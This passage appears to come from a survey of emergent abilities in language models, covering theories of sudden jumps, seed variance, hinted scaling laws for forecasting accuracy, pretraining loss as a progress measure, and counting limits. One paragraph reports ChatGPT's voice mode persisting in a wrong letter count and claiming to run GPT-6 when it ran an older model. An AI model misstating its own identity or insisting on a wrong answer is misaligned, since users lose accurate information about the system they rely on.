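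If the avoidable loss falls as scale to the power $-\alpha$, combinations of $k$ skills need $k^{1/\alpha}$ times the scale. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, derive the same factor for an exact-match test that requires the model to fill in $k$ fields correctly. With $\alpha = 0.5$, going from one field to four moves the apparent jump to 16 times the scale. When they gave such a test to a panel of current models, exact match stayed near zero until a single system passed, while a score with partial credit rose smoothly. One passing system is weak evidence for the factor itself. But the match between the two derivations suggests that a curve of final scores can't distinguish a model that combines skills late from a test that requires many correct parts, so researchers need to measure the component skills separately.

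Other theories of composition do predict a sharp change. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained small models on an artificial language with two kinds of rules. A grammar set the order of the parts of speech, and a table of constraints set which properties each thing could have, so that a man could walk but a telephone could not. During training, performance on several narrower tasks began to improve suddenly at about the points where the models had learned the grammar and the constraints.

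Lubana and colleagues compare a language model's sudden improvement to percolation, the sudden joining up of a network as links accumulate. Suppose someone adds links at random among 1,000 points. While the points have fewer than one neighbor on average, they form only small islands. By the time they average two neighbors, about 80% of them belong to one connected group. Similarly, a language model that has seen enough pairings of things and properties might be able to work out pairings it has not seen. Lubana and colleagues report that the percolation model predicted how the point of sudden improvement moved when they changed the structure of the training language.

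*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) traces the disagreement to definitions. Most theories tie each skill directly to pieces of text, which makes emergence slow. The transition is sharp if advanced skills instead build on basic ones and a task counts as solved only when a path connects all of its skills. Both are reasonable models of composition, but the full list of skills in natural language and the links between them are unknown, so it is hard to say which fits better.

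### Attention heads that form together

A skill can appear suddenly inside a network because it needs two parts that are of little use alone. The standard example is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a passage and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head makes "Lovelace" a likely next token.

The mechanism uses attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens each token draws information from. One head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Lovelace" carries a record that it followed "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, a second head uses that record to find "Lovelace" and copy it. This copying requires both heads. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that these heads form within a short window of training, and that the model's ability to use its context improves sharply at the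 same time.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such patterns cause the jump or merely accompany it. The study used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, training each size ten times from different random starting values. In one task the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the right number stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. All ten runs learned the task at both 160 and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

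They then took the copy of the model from just before each jump and replaced the attention patterns in 16 of its heads with those from just after, changing nothing else. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier copy already had nearly everything else it needed. They had chosen the 16 heads that most raised the right answer's probability on the same prompt, which somewhat inflates the result. Still, the experiment gives direct evidence of a cause, which a curve of scores cannot.

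Artificial tasks suggest that an ability can take a long time to appear because the model is slow to find the relevant parts of its input. In one task, each cell in a row depended on a few neighboring cells in the previous row. The models took longer to find those cells as the rows got longer, even though the rule stayed equally simple. With rows of 512 cells, they made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When Baherwani and colleagues guided the attention heads toward the right cells, the loss began to fall after about 100 steps, whatever the row length.

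These jumps happen during training, whereas the 2022 definition concerns differences between model sizes. But larger models form the patterns sooner and more reliably, so if all models train for the same number of steps, the small ones may not form them before training ends. The study's language models all had fewer than a billion parameters and its tasks were elementary, so it is unknown whether long division or legal reasoning depends on a similar bottleneck.

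### In-context learning as a common cause

Few-shot prompting relies on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Lu and colleagues argued in 2023 that many supposed emergent abilities reduce to it. On this view, large models have become better at using examples, which raises their scores on every test that supplies them, and haven't acquired dozens of separate abilities. If they are right, the jumps should largely disappear when the prompt contains no examples.

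Du and colleagues weren't testing whether in-context learning explains sudden jumps, but their results give the idea some support. All four of their tasks that showed a threshold had solved examples in the prompt, and none of the four tasks without examples showed a threshold. But another four tasks with examples improved smoothly from the start, so in-context learning can't fully explain which tasks jump. The comparison is also confounded, because the tasks with a threshold were probably the hardest.

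Even where Lu and colleagues are right to attribute an ability to in-context learning, in-context learning still needs an explanation. Lubana and colleagues count it as emergent under their definition, which requires several tasks to improve together because the model has acquired a structure they share. Induction heads, which copy patterns from the prompt, are one such structure. If a model suddenly got better at this copying, many scores could rise at once. The list of emergent abilities would then be shorter, but in-context learning would still have appeared suddenly.

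Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues on philosophical grounds that emergence means the network as a whole has abilities that nobody could derive from its individual neurons, and that accounts based on in-context learning, loss thresholds or metrics all miss this. His usage is closer to the complex-systems sense of emergence than to the 2022 definition. His argument doesn't contradict any of Lu and colleagues' measurements, and it gives no way to predict which tasks will show a jump.

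### Chance differences between training runs

Researchers usually plot one training run at each model size, which can mislead. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 runs at each size. The runs differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed, with few in between.

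As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of runs that reached at least 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs. The one real threshold was at three layers, or two attention heads per layer, where successful runs first appeared in numbers. This was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A model may therefore be able to learn something at a much smaller size than the one at which a single run is likely to show it.

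A made-up example shows how often single runs would mislead. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 0%, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises steadily through 9%, 27%, 63% and 81%. But a team that trains one model at each size has a 74% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 0% to 90%, and another 23% chance of seeing a larger model fail where a smaller one succeeded.

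Chance can also explain some cases in which performance falls and then recovers as models grow, which compounding errors cannot. In a counting task, where models had to list consecutive numbers over a longer range than in training, average accuracy dipped and then rose again as the networks got wider. The average dipped because runs became less likely to succeed, while the successful runs kept improving throughout.

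The runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues scored each addition by the model's loss on its worst token, which changes continuously, so the split was not an artifact of exact match. But in their experiments with language models, the pretraining losses of the different runs were distributed in a single smooth hump. Two runs can look identical on the loss curve even though only one of them has the ability.

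Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers started with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the models further on different mixes of news and exam questions, repeating this 80 times for each mix. When exam questions made up 10% of the text, runs of the 500-million-parameter model split into one group near 0% accuracy and another at 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached about 25% or more.

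On four-option questions, 25% is chance level, and a score near zero means that the model didn't give a valid answer. The experiment therefore shows mostly that models learn the format of an exam by luck, and is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning. A grammar experiment gives better evidence of a real difference in what models learn. Small models had to turn English statements into questions, after training on examples that fitted both the correct rule and a simpler wrong one. With six layers, models learned different rules from the same data. Most of the 80 runs scored 100% on sentences where the two rules give different questions, and some scored 0%.

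Training is so sensitive that tiny differences can matter. Havlík cites a 2021 result by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single starting parameter by one part in ten billion had as much effect as choosing new values for all of them. There is little direct evidence of how much luck affects the largest models, because developers rarely train one twice. Bigger models usually succeeded more reliably in these experiments, so a simple ability may be practically certain at the frontier, while a harder one, close to the limit of what the model can learn, may still depend on the seed.

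### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A flat score can also hide two trends that cancel out. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models on MMLU's 14,042 questions. They divided the questions into ten groups by difficulty and used a continuous score based only on the probability of the right option. As training compute increased, performance on easy questions rose, fell and rose again, while performance on hard questions fell and then rose. These trends roughly offset each other until performance on easy questions began its second rise, at about which point overall accuracy began to rise sharply.

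Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. Across four models of increasing size, accuracy is 25%, 40%, 30% and 70% on the easy half, and 25%, 10%, 20% and 50% on the hard half. The overall scores are 25%, 25%, 25% and 60%. Someone who saw only the overall scores would think that performance hadn't changed until the largest model.

Performance on hard questions may fall because models first learn a shortcut that gives the wrong answer. One MMLU question asks in which direction heat *doesn't* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the negation, and 18% to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the "doesn't" will do worse than one that guesses. For the easy questions,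 Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which a network's error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows.

They found versions of the two trends on six multiple-choice tasks where jumps had been reported, including arithmetic and questions in Persian. Their continuous score smoothed the overall curve on the Persian questions, but the curve still rose sharply on MMLU and arithmetic. Cancellation is therefore a more interesting candidate than another scoring effect, because it could also explain the flat stretch that Du and colleagues saw on MMLU under a continuous score.

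The way Wu and Lo sorted the questions weakens their evidence. They defined a question as hard if models below the threshold did badly on it. Very small models spread their probability almost evenly over the options. As models grow, they put more probability on particular answers, and the questions on which those answers are wrong are classed as hard by definition. Some of the early divergence between easy and hard questions would therefore appear whatever the models were learning. Wu and Lo also chose the threshold by eye, and their 56 models differ in training data and design as well as in compute. A cleaner test would be to sort the questions by something independent of these models, such as how often people get them wrong, and check whether the two trends remain.

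## Predicting a new ability from smaller models

A large training run is too expensive to repeat, so developers test their design choices on small models and extrapolate. Scaling laws predict pretraining loss fairly well, but lower loss doesn't reliably mean better performance on a given task. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) therefore aims to predict test accuracy itself. Developers could then choose data and methods for the tasks they care about, and safety teams could anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous abilities.

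Some safety judgments already rely partly on extrapolation. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, judged that if trends held, further development after OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose a low risk of the kinds it was studying. It based this partly on an aggressive six-month extrapolation of the "time horizon", its measure of how long a task models can complete. It warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power could break the trend.

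The usual way to forecast accuracy is to fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the scores of small models. This fails when all the scores are close to zero, because very different curves fit them equally well. Let $C$ be the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so that $C = 20$ means 10²⁰ FLOPs, and let $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The curves $\sigma(4(C-22))$ and $\sigma(2(C-25))$ both stay below 0.1% up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, too low to distinguish from zero with a test of a few hundred questions. At 10²³ FLOPs, the first curve predicts 98% accuracy and the second predicts 2%.

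Real forecasts can go just as badly wrong. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models' scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. The curve predicted a score close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%.

### Earlier ways to find a trend

One remedy is to measure the tiny success rates more precisely by resampling, as Hu and colleagues did, and then fit a curve to them. The failed Qwen2.5 forecast used 10 attempts at each of 60 problems. In a separate experiment, van Adrichem and colleagues made 4,096 attempts per problem and measured success rates of 0.18% and 0.67% for the same two models. A sigmoid through those two points predicts roughly 20% for the largest model, which is much closer to its actual score.

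But that took about 246,000 answers from each model, and the number needed rises as the success rate falls. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a test of 256 questions would need about 26 million answers to average one success per question. The extrapolation can also be wrong even when the rates are accurate. On the tasks where Hu and colleagues found that improvement sped up with size, a straight line fitted to the small models would have underestimated the larger models' performance.

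In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) train small models further on examples of the task, which makes the jump appear at smaller scales. They repeat this with different amounts of task data and fit a law to the results. They then use the law to forecast the ability in models that have had no such training. This method avoids millions of attempts, but it requires suitable training examples and assumes that the effect of extra training follows a regular pattern as the amount of task data falls to zero.

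Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fit their scaling law across families of public models, so a forecaster doesn't have to train a new series. Will Held used this idea in 2026 to forecast the largest model in Delphi, an open series of models trained on a single recipe. He used a power law to predict each model's loss on the written solutions to the GSM8K math problems, then a sigmoid to convert loss into accuracy. Because all the Delphi models had near-zero accuracy at the time, he fitted the sigmoid to eleven stronger models from outside the series.

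van Adrichem and colleagues tested the two-step method on the same series. When they fitted both steps to small Delphi models alone, it predicted almost zero accuracy at every scale and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 percentage points. With the outside models the second step fitted well, but the forecasts were still poor when they started from much smaller models. The largest model sits near the steepest part of the sigmoid, where a small error in the predicted loss becomes a large error in accuracy. A developer training the world's strongest model would also have no stronger public models to use.

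### Why forecasts of accuracy often fail

A clear trend among small models may not continue in larger ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Lourie and others in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. On other tasks, researchers have seen accuracy rise suddenly, fall as models grow, or fall and then recover. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that on multiple-choice tests, a forecaster must also predict how much probability the larger model will give to each wrong option.

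The small models may also be badly trained. Before each run, developers choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are especially sensitive to these settings. Among models with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With four random tries at each size, a researcher has a 28% chance of finding a good setting for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. Some of the apparent benefit of scale would then come from the larger model's better odds of getting good settings.

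Lourie and colleagues could see no scaling law in the loss when they tried 4 or 16 settings at each size. A rough one appeared with 64 settings, and an accurate one with 256. This suggests that some forecasts fail because of poor experiments, not unpredictable models. Extrapolation is still risky because they also found that small errors compound as the forecast reaches further, and forecasting accuracy adds sources of error beyond those in forecasting the loss.

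### How hinted scaling laws work

van Adrichem and colleagues get small models off zero by giving them part of the answer. A hint level $H$ controls how much help each model receives, and $H = 0$ is the original test. They measure small models at many hint levels, fit one formula to all the scores, and use it to predict a larger model's score at $H = 0$.

They tried three methods:

- **Truncation** puts the beginning of a worked solution in the prompt. At $H = 0.3$, the model sees the first 30%.
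- **Masking** shows the whole solution but blanks out a random share of the words. At $H = 0.3$, 30% of the words remain visible.
- **Logit mixing** lets a stronger "teacher" model influence every token that the tested model writes.

Logits are the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. Logit mixing multiplies the teacher's logits by $H$ and adds them to the tested model's own. Suppose the tested model gives a wrong token a score of 2 and the right token a score of 0, while the teacher gives the wrong token 0 and the right token 3. In plain sampling between the two, the right token has a 12% chance at $H = 0$, 38% at $H = 0.5$ and 73% at $H = 1$. For the Delphi models, the teacher was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the worked solution in its prompt.

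The hints must not give away the answer. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many fields, the researchers had leading models write solutions and then rewrite them to stop before the final step. Only 4 of 600 AIME solutions and 2 of 1,760 HLE solutions still stated the answer.

A hint is useful for forecasting only if it produces different scores for models that all score zero without it. A program that gives the right answer half the time would be useless, because all of these models would then score 50%, however close each was to solving the problems.

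Partial solutions do separate them. Without hints, the Delphi models stay near zero until 10²² FLOPs. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upward scores above 7%. Accuracy rises smoothly with both compute and hint level, and more of one can roughly make up for less of the other. The researchers describe this with the formula

$$L(C,H) = \max\bigl(F,\; L + (A-L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\bigr).$$

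Here $L(C,H)$ is the predicted accuracy, not the loss. $C$ is the logarithm of training compute, or of the number of parameters for model families compared by size. $F$ is a floor, which keeps the prediction flat until the ability appears. $L$ on its own is the lower limit of the sigmoid, and $A$ is the upper limit. $\beta_1$ sets how much scale helps, $\beta_2$ how much hints help, and $\beta_3$ where the rise begins. $F$, $L$, $A$ and the three $\beta$ values come from fitting the formula to the measured scores.

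A made-up example shows how weak models can reveal what a strong one will do. Let $F$ and $L$ be 0, $A$ be 1, $\beta_1 = 2$, $\beta_2 = 8$ and $\beta_3 = -48$:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Hint level | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁹ | 1 | 12% |
| 10²⁰ | 1 | 50% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.5 | 1.8% |
| 10²⁰ | 0 | 0.03% |
| 10²³ | 0 | 12% |

The first two rows show how much a tenfold increase in compute helps, and the second and third show how much the hints help. Those three scores are enough to work out the score in the last row, for a model with a thousand times the compute and no hints. The unhinted score of 0.03% would have been almost no use for predicting it on its own.

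All this assumes that scale helps models solve problems alone in the same way as it helps them use a hint. In one experiment, researchers ranked seven models with true AIME scores between 0.06% and 0.81%. Ranking them with one hinted attempt per problem was about as accurate as using five unhinted attempts, which gives the assumption some support. But the hinted ranking became much less accurate when every problem came with its complete solution, so very strong hints may measure something else.

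### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test was to predict the GSM8K score of the largest Delphi model, which was trained with 10²³ FLOPs and scored 25.9%. The hinted law, fitted using logit mixing and models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, came within 3 percentage points. A standard sigmoid fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points. Hints from much weaker models therefore improved the prediction more than ordinary scores from stronger ones.

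Across the model families and tests in the study, the median error fell from 21 points with the standard law to 4.3 with hints. For every family except Delphi, the researchers averaged a forecast from truncation with one from masking. On the Qwen2.5 example, this average was off by 3.0 points, compared with 88 for the standard law.

Averaging the masking and truncation forecasts was important. On Delphi, masking alone gave forecasts that were far too low beyond ten times the compute, and truncation alone gave forecasts that were far too high. The two errors largely canceled, but they may not on another task. The smallest models also can't make much use of a written hint. Delphi models below 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12% under truncation even when they saw the entire solution up to the answer.

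The Delphi forecast also depended on repeating the small training runs. The researchers averaged three runs at each compute budget below the largest and refitted the law with nine different sets of smaller models. The average error was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 when they used one run per budget. This fits with the large chance differences that Zhao and colleagues found between runs. Repeating small runs takes little compute, since three runs at 10²⁰ FLOPs use 0.3% as much as one at 10²³. But the target was a single run, and another might have scored several points higher or lower, so a match within 3 points may be partly luck.

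The choice of tests is a bigger concern. The main results cover Delphi on GSM8K, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 on AIME, and Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on HLE. The researchers excluded pairs of model family and test in which every model scored zero without hints, because prediction would be trivial, and pairs in which every model scored above zero. The second exclusion removes the cases where a standard law should be most accurate, so the 21-point error overstates how inaccurate such laws are in general.

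The first exclusion matters more for safety. Prediction is trivial only for someone who already knows that the largest model will fail. A safety team whose smaller models all score zero would want to know how often the method predicts a jump that never comes. Two omitted pairs, Qwen2.5 on HLE and Gemma-3 on HLE, would be a useful test because their scores stay between about 2% and 4% at every size. An appendix gives forecasts for those two pairs and for Qwen3 on AIME, but the main tally doesn't include them. Hints beat the standard law in 17 of the tally's 19 comparisons, which aren't independent because they come from only five pairs, refitted with different numbers of small models. The study has no results for Qwen3.5 on AIME.

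Logit mixing has been tested less than the other two methods. It works best with a strong teacher that divides text into the same tokens as the tested models, and many model families lack one. When the researchers used a Qwen2.5 model as the teacher for others in its family, smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones. The smaller models gave their top tokens lower probability, so the teacher's top token replaced theirs more often. At $H = 1$, when the two top tokens differed, the teacher's was chosen 51% of the time with the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 37% with the 7-billion one. Rescaling the teacher's scores cut the forecast error from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the researchers chose that correction after they saw the problem.

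Delphi is also the only one of the five families built as a scaling series on one data recipe. With the others, van Adrichem and colleagues can't tell whether an error comes from their method or from differences in how the developers trained each model. Every forecast needs problems with verified, readable solutions. Hinted laws can therefore help predict when models will manage a task that someone has already solved, but they can't be used to find an ability that nobody has thought to test.

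### Forecasting from pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is attractive as an early warning because measuring it doesn't require a list of tasks. OpenAI published its record of this loss in November 2026, when its chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers use loss as a shared measure of progress. His figures are log-perplexities, which is another name for loss.

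Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed this record for METR. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed sample of internal code that OpenAI had kept out of training. They fitted two straight lines to the losses and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Ordinary scaling would not produce this acceleration, because if compute grows by a constant factor every year and loss follows a power law, the loss falls by less each year.

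The break greatly changes any forecast of when the loss will reach a given level. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI associates a loss of about 0.76 with its first groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70. A forecaster who fitted the trend at the end of 2025 would have used the old rate and expected the fall from 0.76 to that range to take between 2.7 and 3.6 years. At the new rate it would take five or six months.

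A straight line through a few months of models can't show whether the new rate will last. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. In support, gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If gw is right, the steep stretch is a period of catching up and is weak evidence about the next few years.

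Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurements, which Mowshowitz thinks unlikely but possible. The sample of code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can by itself shift the loss per token.

Predicting what a model can do is harder than predicting its loss, and even a perfect forecast of the loss would not be enough. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities, but only if they were trained on the same data. In the ranking experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues, which mixed models from different families, loss on the worked solutions only weakly predicted which model did better on AIME and did not predict which did better on HLE.

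Training after pretraining further weakens the link between loss and ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. As Mowshowitz points out, the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed over the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, though the models became far more capable. A forecast from loss alone would have missed most of that progress.

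Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much scores rise over time among models with the same loss. He took 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, from its loss and release date. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the rate at which the best open models were improving overall. A forecaster could correct for this, but the forecast would then depend on one more trend that might not continue, and Ivanov isn't sure that the trend holds for the leading closed models.

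The 2026 break shows a mismatch in the other direction. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of overall capability, including Epoch's, did not break from their trends when OpenAI's loss did. In a research note of December 5, METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a sevenfold acceleration in loss does not necessarily mean that capabilities accelerated as much.

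According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Pachocki himself acknowledges that loss is not tied to tests that developers could act on and that nobody knows how low it can go. When OpenAI's chart appeared, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss. OpenAI's forecast names a loss range in advance, 0.68 to 0.70, but the "transformative capabilities" it predicts there could cover almost anything. Unless OpenAI also names the tasks, nobody will be able to say whether the forecast was right.

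## Counting: how far models get and how they err

A model can do well on one kind of counting test and badly on another. Letters in a word are hard to count because the model receives the word as one or a few tokens, without its spelling. Items in a list are at least separate in the text. In a row of identical symbols, nothing distinguishes one item from the next. In an image, the model must also find the objects and decide what counts as a single object.

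### Letters in a word

In 2024, people began asking language models how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry" to show how the models fail. Most models answered 2, according to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024). GPT-4 correctly answered 3 when the user first had it list the letters in order and then asked about the list. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model code-named Strawberry, answered 3 without this help but took about 22 seconds.

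By November 2025, the leading models could answer the original question, but small changes to it still caused errors. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) gives an example where Gemini failed because "strawberry" had an extra "r" and the question included a distracting parenthesis. It also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often models fail. If developers did train on the question, a correct answer is weak evidence that a model can count letters in general. A test on many ordinary words is more informative. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) drew 500 words at random and asked, among other things, how many letters and how many distinct letters each had (10 and 8 for "strawberry").

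Some products still made such mistakes in 2026. In June, *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reported that Google's AI Overview kept finding the letter "p" in "Google" and that ChatGPT miscounted the "n"s in the days of the week. In September, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) described a viral video in which ChatGPT's voice mode found three "e"s in "seventeen" and kept giving that answer after spelling the word out. Landymore also reported that the voice mode said it was running GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee explained that it was using an older model, GPT-Live-1, and hadn't passed the question to a stronger one. The video is therefore evidence about a product that millions of people might use, not about the best model of the time.

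### Items in a list

Models can also miscount short lists of ordinary words. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B on lists of 3 to 15 items, such as "water office car fish friend story rock fire road forest phone". At three odd lengths, the model was right 0% to 25% of the time. It tended to answer 12 for lists of 11 and 14 for lists of 15. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters had a milder version of this problem. On lists of 10 to 15 common words, it was 25 percentage points more accurate at even lengths than at odd ones.

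Errors like these suggest that models are biased toward some numbers. McCoy and colleagues had found such a bias in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 30 lists of each length from 1 to 100. GPT-4 was much more accurate when the right answer was a common number such as 100 than when it was a rarer one such as 83. When it counted words, its accuracy had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the number appears in web text and 0.70 with the number's size. Frequency and size are hard to separate because small numbers are also common, but size alone can't explain why GPT-4 did better on 100 than on 83.

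The preference also shows up in newer models that process video. *RepProbe* (2026) asked models how many times someone in a clip repeated an action. The frequency of each answer from 1 to 20 correlated at 0.41 with how common the number word is. The models answered 10 in 13.7% of cases and 12 in 7.6%, where an even spread would give 5% each. A model that leans toward common answers will score higher on a test full of round numbers than on one with random counts.

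### Rows of identical symbols

The most extensive data come from Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, which asked models to count the items in rows such as "a, a, a, a". The first version, published in May 2026, covered more than 100 model variants. Each model received 16 rows of random length within a range, for example 28 to 36 items. If it kept its error below 5%, it moved on to longer ranges, such as 51 to 77 and then 102 to 154. Once it failed, the procedure tested lengths in between to find the model's limit. Every model lost count on rows far shorter than the longest text it could accept.

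The latest version covers 205 models and replaces the ladder with a simpler scan. The model counts one row of each length, starting from a single item, and gets credit only for the exact number. Dai and Fan define the counting capacity as the length at which exact answers stop being the majority. They fit this length to all of a model's answers because nearly all models make an isolated error well before reaching it. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. The table gives some of their results for models with reasoning switched off and on.

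| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

Accuracy falls abruptly, typically from above 80% to below 20% while the row grows by only about a tenth of the model's capacity. If models slipped independently on each item, accuracy would be $p^L$, where $p$ is the chance of counting an item correctly and $L$ is the row's length. It would then fall from 80% to 20% only when the row became 7.2 times as long. Raju and Netrapalli's formula for correlated errors gives a faster drop, but the row must still become 2.7 times as long. So models don't seem to lose count by steadily accumulating small slips.

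Past the boundary, many wrong answers are round numbers, and others are off by a round amount. In one scan, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors past its boundary, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low, so their last two digits were correct. When Dai and Fan asked it for only the last digit of the count, it was right for 233 of 240 rows with up to 479 items, although its capacity for whole answers in the same experiment was 367.

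One possible explanation was that the model counts correctly but makes a mistake in writing a three-digit number. Dai and Fan therefore repeated the test with the answer in English words or as separate digits. In the seven setups that followed the instructions, capacity with words was between 0.80 and 1.28 times the capacity with ordinary digits, with a median of 1.00. Gemini 3.7 Flash still dropped hundreds, writing "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297. The format of the final answer therefore isn't the cause, though the model may have made the writing mistake while reasoning before it answered.

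A model's counting capacity depends more on what it counts than on how it writes the answer. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Across 16 models and 11 combinations of symbol and separator, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale), and differences between combinations accounted for 6%. Among six open models with similar capacities, however, the shares were 39% and 30%. Repeated scans of one model can differ by 20 to 30%, so small differences in the table mean little.

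In the first version of their paper, Dai and Fan concluded that models count with a finite set of internal states, "analogous to counting on fingers", and guess when the states run out. In the latest version, they drop this from their main argument and propose instead that counting measures "task modeling", the ability to keep a running summary that depends on every step so far and isn't contained in any single token. They call this a hypothesis and say they have not shown that a model must count well to carry out long tasks.

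Retreating from the earlier explanation seems right, because a model that had run out of ways to keep count should not still get the last digit right. The evidence for the new explanation is suggestive. Counting capacity correlates with METR's time horizon even after controlling for general capability, with a partial correlation of 0.74. But that figure is based on only 24 models, and Dai and Fan found it by searching through 66 benchmarks. The correlation survives a correction for that search, though it is unclear whether knowing a model's counting capacity improves predictions of its time horizon.

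### Dots and photographs

Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine models on counting black dots against a white background. For each model they estimated the largest number of dots up to which it stayed at least 80% accurate. The results ranged from 3 dots for Grok 4.20 to 150 for both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both estimates of 150 are rough, with 95% intervals of 100 to 200 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 50 to 200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro is wider because its accuracy dipped at one intermediate number of dots.

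Both Gemini models did much worse on photographs. They gave the exact number about half the time with 8 to 80 objects, and about 20% of the time with 61 to 80. Even on photographs of 2 to 10 objects they scored 89% and 92%, so a model that can count 60 dots almost perfectly still gets about one in ten of these easy photographs wrong. Much of the difficulty probably lies in finding the objects, because they overlap and vary in size, while dots are all alike and easy to tell from the background.

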